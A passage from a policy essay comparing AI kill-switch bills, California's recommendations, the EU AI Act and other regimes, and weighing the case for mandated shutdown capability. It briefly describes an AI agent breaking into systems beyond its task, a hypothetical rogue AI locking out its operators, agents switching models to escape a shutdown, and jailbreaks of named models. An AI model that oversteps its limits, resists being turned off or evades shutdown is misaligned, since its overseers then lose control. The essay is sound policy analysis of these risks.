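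The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is broader. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most capable models to write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). According to WLRN, the commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience. This would fill two gaps in Lieu's bill, since the secretary could act before an incident and could intervene while a model was still in training.

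As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would override only state laws that protect the public less than the federal law does. A week later, there was still no bill text for the revised version. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* describes further changes, including fines related to near misses and access for independent reviewers inside the companies.

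On the same day, three other representatives released an outline of a SAFE AI Act. It would let the government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger" and leave states free to adopt stronger rules. In September, legislators Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence. Their definition of superintelligence includes systems that match human cognitive performance, so the ban might prohibit much of what the institute would allow with a proof.

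### California returns to the kill switch

On 18 September 2026, two years after he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom gave state agencies until 16 November to advise him on several of its ideas. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) required them to assess the feasibility and likely effect of four changes to the law: placing independent verifiers inside the laboratories, having them check the companies' safety documents, requiring a kill switch for frontier models, and widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss of control. A verifier would have to confirm on an ongoing basis that the kill switch worked, which the AI Kill Switch Act does not require.

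The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and the governor released it two days later. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it with advice from its Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. It proposes that the state, rather than each company, set the baseline standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. This would be a substantial change from SB 53, which lets each company choose its own promises.

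Licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into test procedures. They would need enough access to the models to run the tests and would give the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency report. The state could revoke the licence of a verifier that lacked independence or technical skill.

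It is difficult for auditors to stay independent when the company they are testing pays them. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports a suggestion that state officials assign the auditors. That would help, though an auditor who hopes for a job at a laboratory would still have a reason to avoid offending it.

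Developers would also have to prepare shutdown protocols and demonstrate that they could carry them out. If a company refused to contain a dangerous system, state officials could order it to stop immediately. UA.News gives the conditions:

1. Officials need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people will lose control.
2. They must choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat.
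3. The order takes effect at once, before a court has reviewed it, but the developer can challenge it and ask for a temporary injunction.
4. Officials must withdraw the order once the imminent danger has passed.
5. The Office of Emergency Services investigates afterwards and updates its safety guidance.

If a model began helping customers plan attacks on water systems, and blocking one feature would prevent this, the second condition would rule out shutting down the whole service. The California plan sets out more carefully than Lieu's bill how an order ends, and it would let officials act before anything had gone wrong.

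Bureau of AI objects that terms such as "emergency" and "serious and immediate danger" leave officials to judge under pressure. This is true, but detailed triggers don't remove the problem. The AI Kill Switch Act's definitions are much more detailed, yet they are broad enough to cover the limericks and may be too narrow to cover Fable 5. A legislature could reduce the discretion by listing examples of sufficient evidence, such as two independent reproductions of a dangerous result, while allowing officials to act on something equally serious that nobody had foreseen.

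The report's proposals go beyond shutdown and would let the state limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor without human help. They would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

None of this is binding, because Newsom's order creates no enforceable rights and the report's recommendations need legislation. State legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, when they return to Sacramento. Bureau of AI reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with them from January. Even if a law passes quickly, the verifiers it relies on might not be ready, because the order gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for approving them.

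### The European stop button

The European Union's AI Act requires a kind of kill switch for particular uses of AI, rather than for the most capable models. It classes a system as high-risk if, for example, a company uses it to sort job applicants or to manage part of a power grid. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing a system must be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

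Of the texts compared here, Article 14 is the closest to how engineers design emergency stops, because it takes into account that stopping can itself be dangerous. However, the button is for whoever uses the system. A hospital worker could stop the hospital's own system but not other copies of the model, and Article 14 gives no official the power to press the button.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to change how they behave, including by poisoning their training data. For most high-risk uses, the provider can assess its own compliance and document the result. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the compliance deadline to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for others, mainly those built into regulated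 products.

Separate duties already apply to general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks. The EU AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundredth of the institute's cap, poses such risks. Under Article 55, providers must test these models, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, protect the model and its infrastructure, and report serious incidents. The code of practice explains in more detail how companies that sign it can meet these duties. Providers don't have to build a stop button, but the European Commission can require them to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It can also fine them on roughly the same scale as for high-risk systems. A 3% fine for a company with a turnover of $50 billion would be $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the highest daily fine under the AI Kill Switch Act.

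The reporting duty may not cover a break-in that reveals a dangerous capability but does little damage, because an incident counts as serious only if it leads to harm such as death, serious damage to property or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53 has much the same gap. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and hasn't disclosed whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI attributes this at least partly to uncertainty about what the EU law covers.

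### Voluntary promises, Britain and China

In Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies became the first to sign commitments that the press described as including a kill switch. They promised to set their own thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. This promise doesn't require a mechanism for stopping a model already in use. The companies also promised to invest in cybersecurity to protect unreleased model weights. They face no penalty for breaking these commitments.

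The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary too. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The auditor could examine a company's kill switch, but nobody could enforce the accord in court if the company ignored the findings.

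Britain has no comparable statute. Its 2025 code of practice on AI cybersecurity is voluntary, and the government's September 2026 update on AI policy listed no bill on frontier models.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public. Providers must stop producing illegal content when they find it. If a user does something illegal with the service, the provider must warn them, restrict their access or end it. Regulators can order a provider to suspend the service if it refuses to correct a violation or if the violation is serious. Suspension depends on whether someone broke the law, which in China includes broad rules on political content, so this power serves a different purpose from a switch for stopping an AI that has escaped control.

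The powers to order a stop therefore look like this:

| Text | Who could order a stop | When | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | US Department of Homeland Security | After a covered incident | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act | US commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Under revision |
| California's 2026 recommendations | State officials | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of lost control | Not yet a bill |
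| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | When it judges withdrawal necessary | In force |
| China's generative AI measures | Chinese regulators | Serious or uncorrected violation | In force |

### How the texts compare with the four requirements

The next table compares the main texts with the institute's list. "Indirect" means that a text names no standard for the property but would cover it through a general duty to manage severe risks.

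| Text | Cybersecurity | Controllability | Kill switch | Malicious use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Reasonable protection, even against sophisticated attackers | Indirect | Full shutdown capability before training | Reasonable care to prevent catastrophic misuse |
| SB 53 (in force) | Published account of how weights are secured | Indirect, through published risk assessments | None | Indirect, through published risk assessments |
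| AI Kill Switch Act | None | Reports and orders after loss of control | Ability to stop inference, cut off users and shut down | Ability to suspend risky accounts |
| FRONTIER Act | Indirect | Indirect | Government may suspend development | Indirect |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Guidelines on verifying agents' builders | Guidelines on tracking and monitoring agents | None | Guidelines on accepted uses |
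| California's 2026 recommendations | State security standards | Limits on recursive self-improvement | Demonstrated shutdown and state orders | Indirect, through state safety standards |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Resistance to tampering | Human oversight | Stop button and safe state | Provider must consider foreseeable misuse |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Protection of model and infrastructure | Indirect | Commission may withdraw the model | Indirect |
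| Seoul commitments | Investment in protecting unreleased weights | Indirect | Promise not to develop or deploy above a threshold | Indirect |
| China's generative AI measures | Mostly under other laws | None | Regulators may suspend the service | Duty to act against illegal use |

None of these texts requires a formal proof. The strongest evidence any of them would require is continuing inspection by an independent verifier, which California is considering. That is much better than a company's own assurance, but it belongs in the institute's lower tiers, with audits and risk estimates. The texts are vaguest about controllability. Several penalise or respond to a loss of control, but none requires evidence, before people use a system, that it won't resist being turned off.

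None of these laws or bills requires a non-removable kill switch. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to "maintain" theirs, so removing one would be illegal and subject to a fine, but the bill wouldn't make removal difficult. A fine may deter a developer with offices and bank accounts in the United States, but not the AI itself or a thief with a copy of the weights. The House sponsor's version of the Chip Security Act doesn't require a kill switch in the hardware either.

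The Future of Life Institute nevertheless supports the AI Kill Switch Act. Hamza Chaudhry, who leads its work on AI and national security, said in the sponsors' announcement that the government needs both the technical means and the legal authority to deactivate dangerous systems. The bill would provide most of the authority, but companies would have to build the technical means, and Homeland Security would decide how well those means must work.

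## The case for a mandate and the objections to it

Lieu's bill would require companies to be able to stop an AI system. The Future of Life Institute wants much more, since under its standards nobody could deploy an AGI until the authorities had certified a proof of all four properties. The argument for such a mandate has five premises:

1. An AGI could cause a catastrophe.
2. The four properties would prevent much of the harm.
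3. Developers won't secure these properties unless the law makes them.
4. Authorities can tell whether a system has them.
5. A mandate would bind the developers who matter.

Someone could accept all five premises and still oppose the mandate because of the harm it could do. Governments might abuse their power over AI, honest users would suffer when a system stopped, and useful systems might never reach the market. The argument therefore needs a sixth premise, that the mandate would prevent more harm than it caused.

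### How much harm is at stake?

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for a report on AI policy. According to TIME, they warned in June 2025 that AI without proper safeguards could cause "potentially irreversible harms", and noted that OpenAI's o3 had reportedly outperformed 94% of virologists on a key evaluation. They also described recent signs of deception by AI models as "currently benign".

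Both sides now cite the Hugging Face break-in. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says that by most accounts the system simply did what it was directed to do and found security flaws while doing so. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, thinks the lack of malice makes the incident more worrying. He gives the example of sending his son to buy milk with $4 when the price has risen to $5. His son would come home without milk rather than rob a bank, but Lieu doubts that an agent fixed on its goal would have the same common sense.

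Lieu is right that agents can cross serious boundaries while pursuing an ordinary task. But the damage fell far short of a catastrophe, and neither man estimates how likely one is. The case for a mandate depends heavily on that probability. Suppose a mandate costs the economy $20 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The mandate pays for itself only if it lowers the annual probability of a catastrophe by at least 0.2 percentage points. If that probability is 1%, the mandate has to remove at least a fifth of the risk to be worthwhile, and if it is 0.1%, the mandate isn't worthwhile even if it removes all of the risk.

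Nobody has good data for this estimate. Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* reports that the California experts called this an "evidence dilemma" because governments have to decide before a large body of evidence exists.

### Would the four properties prevent it?

In the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a group of lawyers and technologists imagine a rogue AI that attacks air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers to lock out its operators. They argue that a kill switch wouldn't solve this problem and would create new dangers for infrastructure. They favor rigorous testing, security by design and resilience instead.

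In their scenario, cybersecurity and controllability have already failed by the time anyone tries to use the kill switch. The objection is therefore stronger against a law that requires only a kill switch than against the institute's list, which also includes those two properties.

Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, raises a different problem in USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*. An agent's harness, the software around its model, may be only 20 to 30 lines of code, and it can switch to another company's model if the first stops responding. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that the agent stops.

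This seems too pessimistic if the other models are weaker, because an agent that has to switch to a weaker model can do less damage. But if an equally capable model is available from a foreign company or as a free download, stopping the first one achieves little. The second premise therefore depends heavily on the fifth.

### Would developers do it anyway?

The Future of Life Institute says voluntary commitments fail because a company that keeps them may lose to one that doesn't. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after heavy lobbying, Aguirre (2024) said the companies believed they should "play by their own rules and be accountable to no one". He argued that the bill would only have held them to safety testing they had already promised.

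Even without a mandate, developers have spent a lot on safety, including Control Room and classifiers against misuse. They also have to worry about lawsuits. CalMatters reports that in November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents.

Lawsuits give a developer too little incentive to prevent damage that exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 billion and lowers the probability of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The safeguard is worth $10 billion to the public, but at most $500 million to the owners of a $500 billion company, because they can't lose more than the company is worth. They might decline to buy it even if they had no competitors.

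Thierer replies that a mandate may make companies less ambitious. They could settle for "a sort of false baseline of safety", only meeting the government's requirements instead of competing to be safer. This could well happen at companies that already do more than the law would require. But competition hasn't brought the others up to their level. FAR.AI could find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for $58, while it estimated that one for Fable 5 would cost more than $14,000. A legal minimum would matter most for the weakest safeguards, and public scores could still reward companies that exceed it, as crash-test ratings do for carmakers.

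Some developers themselves now want rules. In a June 2026 essay quoted by Rozenshtein, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment" of models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, he wanted mandatory third-party testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three risks. His co-founder Jack Clark told the BBC that society "might want to eventually pass rules around" kill switches, though neither he nor Amodei asks for a formal proof.

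Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, drew a different conclusion from the attack on his company. Reason quotes him as saying that AI safety will be solved "in the open, collaboratively, with broad access to AI for every defender".

Nvidia opposes kill switches in chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, also pushed back against Amodei's September call for a collective slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026). But the company sells tools for containing agents. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* describes Sentry, a hardware-level product launched in September to monitor agents and quarantine those that leave their boundaries.

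### Who decides, what stops and on what evidence?

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who activates a kill switch, what it shuts off and when using it is justified. All three questions were in dispute when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

The Commerce Department issued its order by letter and didn't publish the legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks it most likely used a power to impose an export licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public consultation. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that Amazon's jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and exposed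 only minor flaws. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar capabilities. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already fighting Anthropic in court, publicly celebrated the order.

Thierer calls a compulsory kill switch over any communications technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused" and sees it as a threat to free speech. According to Reason, similar fears helped defeat a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch". The R Street Institute asks whether the government can now shut down an American laboratory every time someone reports a vulnerability.

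Lieu draws the opposite conclusion from the same episode. Officials had to improvise with a trade law that gave them no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown, and he writes that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure". Rozenshtein agrees that Congress should set standards and a process if the federal government intends to switch models on and off.

Lieu seems to have the better argument on this point, because the government has already shown that it can stop a model without a kill switch law. But a new statute would restrain officials only if they had to use it. If they could still choose the export law, the statute would simply give them a second power. Congress could prevent this by making the new procedure the only lawful way to order an emergency shutdown.

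Officials could also threaten a shutdown without ordering one, which would leave courts with no order to review. Suppose a chatbot earns its developer $137 million a day, and an official telephones before an election to complain about its answers on a candidate. If he mentions the shutdown power, the company may quietly change the answers. A law could discourage this by requiring officials to publish every request they make under it, but that requirement would be hard to enforce.

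According to Világgazdaság's *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026), a Hungarian report, Republican senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would keep the switch with the developer. The report points out a problem with this approach, which is that the final safeguard would belong to companies racing one another to build more powerful models.

Greg Farough of the Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' control over software, accepts the idea of a kill switch. But in FOSS Force's *The FSF's Warning on AI Kill Switches* (2026), he objects to "such centralization of power over our computing", even if an independent organisation checks the switch. He wants the individual user's freedom to come first. A switch controlled by the user would protect people from their own agents, but it wouldn't protect others from a user who wants his agent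 to attack a hospital.

### Firms and hospitals that depend on the model

Kohli (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*, complained that when Fable 5 was shut down, businesses around the world lost a model they had built their daily work on. CEPA, a Washington think tank, adds that the shutdown hurt people who were using the models to defend computer systems. The order, which was meant to prevent cyberattacks, may therefore have made some easier.

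Foreign users had no say in the order. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* warns that Britain's economy is exposed if another government can cut off such technology by sending a letter. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, replies that the order may have been misguided but wasn't a deliberate kill switch against Europe. Even if that is true, a hospital that loses its software has the same problem whatever the order's intent.

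Dependence on a model also makes shutting it down harder to justify. Suppose a shutdown would prevent $10 billion of harm if an alarm is genuine. If an unnecessary shutdown costs $100 million, the rule *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*) implies that officials should act once the probability that the alarm is genuine exceeds about 1%. If so many firms rely on the model that an unnecessary shutdown costs $10 billion, the threshold rises to 50%. A government that wants a usable switch therefore has to limit this cost early by requiring important services to keep a fallback.

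Small firms may need help with this because they are more likely to depend on a single model, as Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio said that a shutdown could disrupt work overnight, but that clear requirements might also make firms more willing to invest in AI. He could be right about both, since a firm can plan for a known procedure more easily than for an unexpected letter.

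### Do regulators have the staff and access?

A regulator can't certify systems without enough people to examine them. Suppose ten developers each release a substantial update every month, and each review takes five specialists two months. The regulator would need 100 specialists. With only 50, it would complete half the reviews, and the backlog would grow by 60 a year.

A government could afford 100 specialists. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had nearly 3,000 staff in 2024 for fewer than 100 working reactors. But AI companies want to hire most of the people who can judge a safety case for an AGI, and can pay them more than a government can.

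California may soon have the power to oversee AI before it has the staff to do it. Newsom said in late November that his administration had drafted a bill, and he wants legislators to pass it within 30 days (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). The criteria for licensing verifiers aren't due until 1 May 2027, and Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives 1 December 2027 as the deadline for key work on a separate register of auditors.

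Even outside evaluators who are willing to do the work have had trouble getting enough access. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025) reports that METR said it had only "limited access" for an evaluation in 2024. A mandate could solve this problem more easily than the shortage of staff, since the law can make access a condition of the certificate.

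Regulators short of staff often let the industry do some of the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows employees of aircraft manufacturers to approve parts of a design on its behalf. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people, after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. Congressional investigators partly blamed the FAA's delegation of checks to Boeing.

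Outside auditors may not be much better if the company chooses and pays them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in a two-year experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when true emissions were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories then polluted less. The result supports the suggestion that California's officials, not the companies, should assign AI auditors.

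A compulsory levy could pay for the auditors. The sponsors of a California ballot initiative, which the attorney general summarised in February 2026, proposed a seven-member AI Safety Commission (California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026)). According to the California Legislative Analyst's Office, the commission would certify companies' plans every year and charge the companies fees and annual assessments. The companies would still provide the money, but they couldn't withhold it from an auditor who displeased them.

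### How airliners, reactors and medicines win approval

The institute argues that AI companies should have to show that their products are safe, as other companies do. Regulators do hold other industries to strict rules, but they approve airliners, reactors and medicines without a complete proof of safety.

| Product | What the regulator asks for | What happens after approval |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner | Tests, fault trees and a controlled way of writing software | Accident investigations and compulsory repairs |
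| Nuclear reactor | Conservative design rules and a risk estimate | Inspectors based at the plant |
| Medicine | Clinical trials that show benefits outweigh risks | Reports of side effects, and withdrawal if necessary |
| AGI under tier 3 | Formal proof that it meets the specifications | Not specified |

Aviation regulators based their main numerical safety limit on past accident rates. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of onboard systems caused about a tenth of these. To keep new aircraft from doing worse, regulators allowed one such accident per ten million flight hours. They assumed that an aircraft's systems could fail catastrophically in about 100 ways and divided the allowance equally among them, which limited the probability of each to one in a billion per flight hour.

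No manufacturer can confirm this by flying. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would take 1,000 years to complete the three billion hours that the 3/n rule requires. Engineers instead combine the failure rates of components, and no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe. For software, regulators ask developers to trace critical code to written requirements and to test the conditions behind each decision the program makes, rather than to show a failure rate. Developers can choose to replace some tests with formal proofs.

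In its comparison with nuclear power, the institute wrongly says that US regulators require an annual meltdown risk below one in a million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for damage to a reactor's core is one in 10,000 per year, and one in a million is its guideline for a large release of radioactivity. Both are goals that guide the commission's decisions, and plants don't have to prove they meet them. Power reactors worldwide have operated for about 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have melted down, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Newer designs should be safer, but this record is a reason to be cautious about calculated risks.

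The institute also says that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves only drugs whose side effects fall below an acceptable level. That level depends on the drug's benefit, so the FDA approves cancer drugs with side effects it would never allow in a headache pill. A side effect that appears in none of a trial's 3,000 patients could still affect one in 1,000 people who take the drug. Rarer harms appear only after the drug is on sale. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after approval, because long-term use raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

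Tier 3 does not account for benefits. An AGI that might cure several cancers would need the same proof as one that writes advertisements. A regulator could reasonably accept more risk for the first, as the FDA would.

These industries also learned from accidents, and the institute fears that an AGI's first serious accident might be impossible to recover from. If so, it makes sense to demand stronger evidence for an AGI than for an airliner. But regulators would then have no accident record to base a number on, and no reliable list of the ways an AGI can fail.

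### Approval in every country of use

Under tier 3, authorities must certify an AGI in every country where people can use it. Suppose a developer wants to sell in 190 countries, and each authority independently has a 99% chance of approving a sound application. The chance that all of them approve is about 15%. The developer could still sell in the countries that approved if it could block users in the rest, but Anthropic couldn't separate foreign from American users in June.

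Aviation avoids most of this duplication because countries generally accept one another's certificates for visiting aircraft, and regulators check a foreign design instead of repeating the whole assessment. This works only while regulators trust one another. China grounded the 737 MAX two days before the FAA did, and Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights with it only in January 2023, more than two years after the FAA let it fly again in November 2020.

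Formal proofs should be easier to share in one respect, since any country could run the same checker and get the same result. But governments would argue about the specification. One country might count criticism of the ruling party as "malicious use" while another might not. For an open-weight model, the strictest government's definition would in effect apply everywhere.

### Foreign and open-weight systems

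Thierer points out that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems, and fears that strict rules would put American developers at a disadvantage. He cites commercial drones, saying that years of approvals and paperwork held the United States back while China came to dominate the market. China's manufacturing strength probably mattered too. Strict certification hasn't stopped American and European companies from dominating the market for large airliners.

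Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) think that the United States can't use export controls to stop frontier AI from spreading, but can regulate AI at home without stifling competition. A country can also apply its rules to foreign companies that sell there. It has much less power over a model that its citizens download from abroad and run on their own computers.

The Future of Life Institute replies that racing ahead is pointless, because an uncontrollable AGI would threaten the country that built it more than any rival would. Whether this persuades the country's leaders depends on how likely they think they are to lose control. Let *A* be the advantage they expect from building an AGI first, *L* the loss if they lose control of it, and *q* the probability of that loss. Building is worthwhile on average if (1 − *q*)*A* > *qL*, so they should stop only if *q* is above *A*/(*A* + *L*). If the loss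 would be 50 times the advantage, the threshold is about 2%. Leaders who put the risk at 1% would then go ahead, but at 10% they would have a selfish reason to accept the mandate.

A national mandate could still be worthwhile if most of the leading developers were in the country that imposed it. It would also give others some time to prepare before open models caught up. But without an agreement that included China, it wouldn't permanently keep an unproven AGI from being deployed somewhere in the world.

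### A definition that is too wide or too easy to avoid

Even at home, a mandate binds only the systems its definition covers. The institute's definition has a loophole, based on Nguyen's account of the harness. A company could sell a general and intelligent model without the software that makes it autonomous, and classify it as tier 2. A customer could then turn it into an uncertified AGI by adding 30 lines of code. Aguirre's broader wording would close this loophole but also put almost any capable chatbot in tier 3.

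Newsom objected to the breadth of SB 1047 when he vetoed it. The R Street Institute quotes his objection to applying "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large models. The Governor of California announced in November that the state's new baseline standards should bind all AI companies, but UA.News reports that the recommendations cover major developers of advanced models. It is therefore still unclear whether a start-up with five employees would be covered.

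*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposed using several criteria, such as a model's abilities, number of users and level of risk, instead of computing power alone. It also proposed updating the thresholds as the technology changes. A regulator could also test new models and designate by name the ones it considers AGI. Companies would find this harder to avoid than a fixed definition, but it would give officials more discretion. A government with a grudge against one company could designate that company's model and overlook a rival's.

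### Does a demand for proof amount to a ban?

Nobody can yet prove that a large neural network meets the four specifications, so tier 3 would keep every AGI off the market for now. The institute presents its standards as an incentive and expects companies to innovate to meet them.

Past mandates suggest that requiring something nobody can yet build works when engineers already have a promising approach. In 1970, Congress told carmakers to cut the main pollutants in exhaust by 90% within about five years. The companies protested and won some delays, but most American cars of the 1975 model year had catalytic converters. In 1990, California required zero-emission cars to make up 2% of the largest carmakers' sales by 1998, but it dropped that deadline in 1996 because the batteries weren't good enough. Proofs about AGI look more like electric cars in 1990, since researchers have proved properties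 of small programs but have no agreed way to formalise deception or misuse.

Many people would welcome a ban. LINKS's *The silent bomb* reports that tens of thousands have signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September poll in which half of American adults said AI development should pause. Lieu gives a higher figure, 86%, for support of compulsory kill switches, but voters who want companies to be able to stop an AI don't necessarily want to ban it.

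The Future of Life Institute thinks people would lose little, because narrower tools could deliver almost all of AGI's benefits. It notes that governments have already banned human cloning and biological weapons. Neither is a very good precedent, because cloning people promised little profit and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. An AGI could be worth trillions of dollars, so the temptation to cheat would be greater.

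Thierer would see a ban as giving China an advantage. Amodei wants to slow frontier development, but he would make deployment depend on an outside assessment of risk, which a developer could pass without a proof. Aguirre's safety case is closer to such an assessment than to the institute's tier 3. The choice of evidence matters as much as the list of four properties, because some systems could be deployed on the strength of a good enough safety case, but none could meet a requirement for proof until there was a breakthrough.

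A legislature that wants a moratorium should debate it openly, because a ban written as a technical standard is easy to weaken without anyone noticing. The institute leaves the exact specifications open, so officials under pressure from a company with a finished AGI could accept a proof that a small stop module works as designed and announce that the system had met the requirement for a non-removable kill switch.
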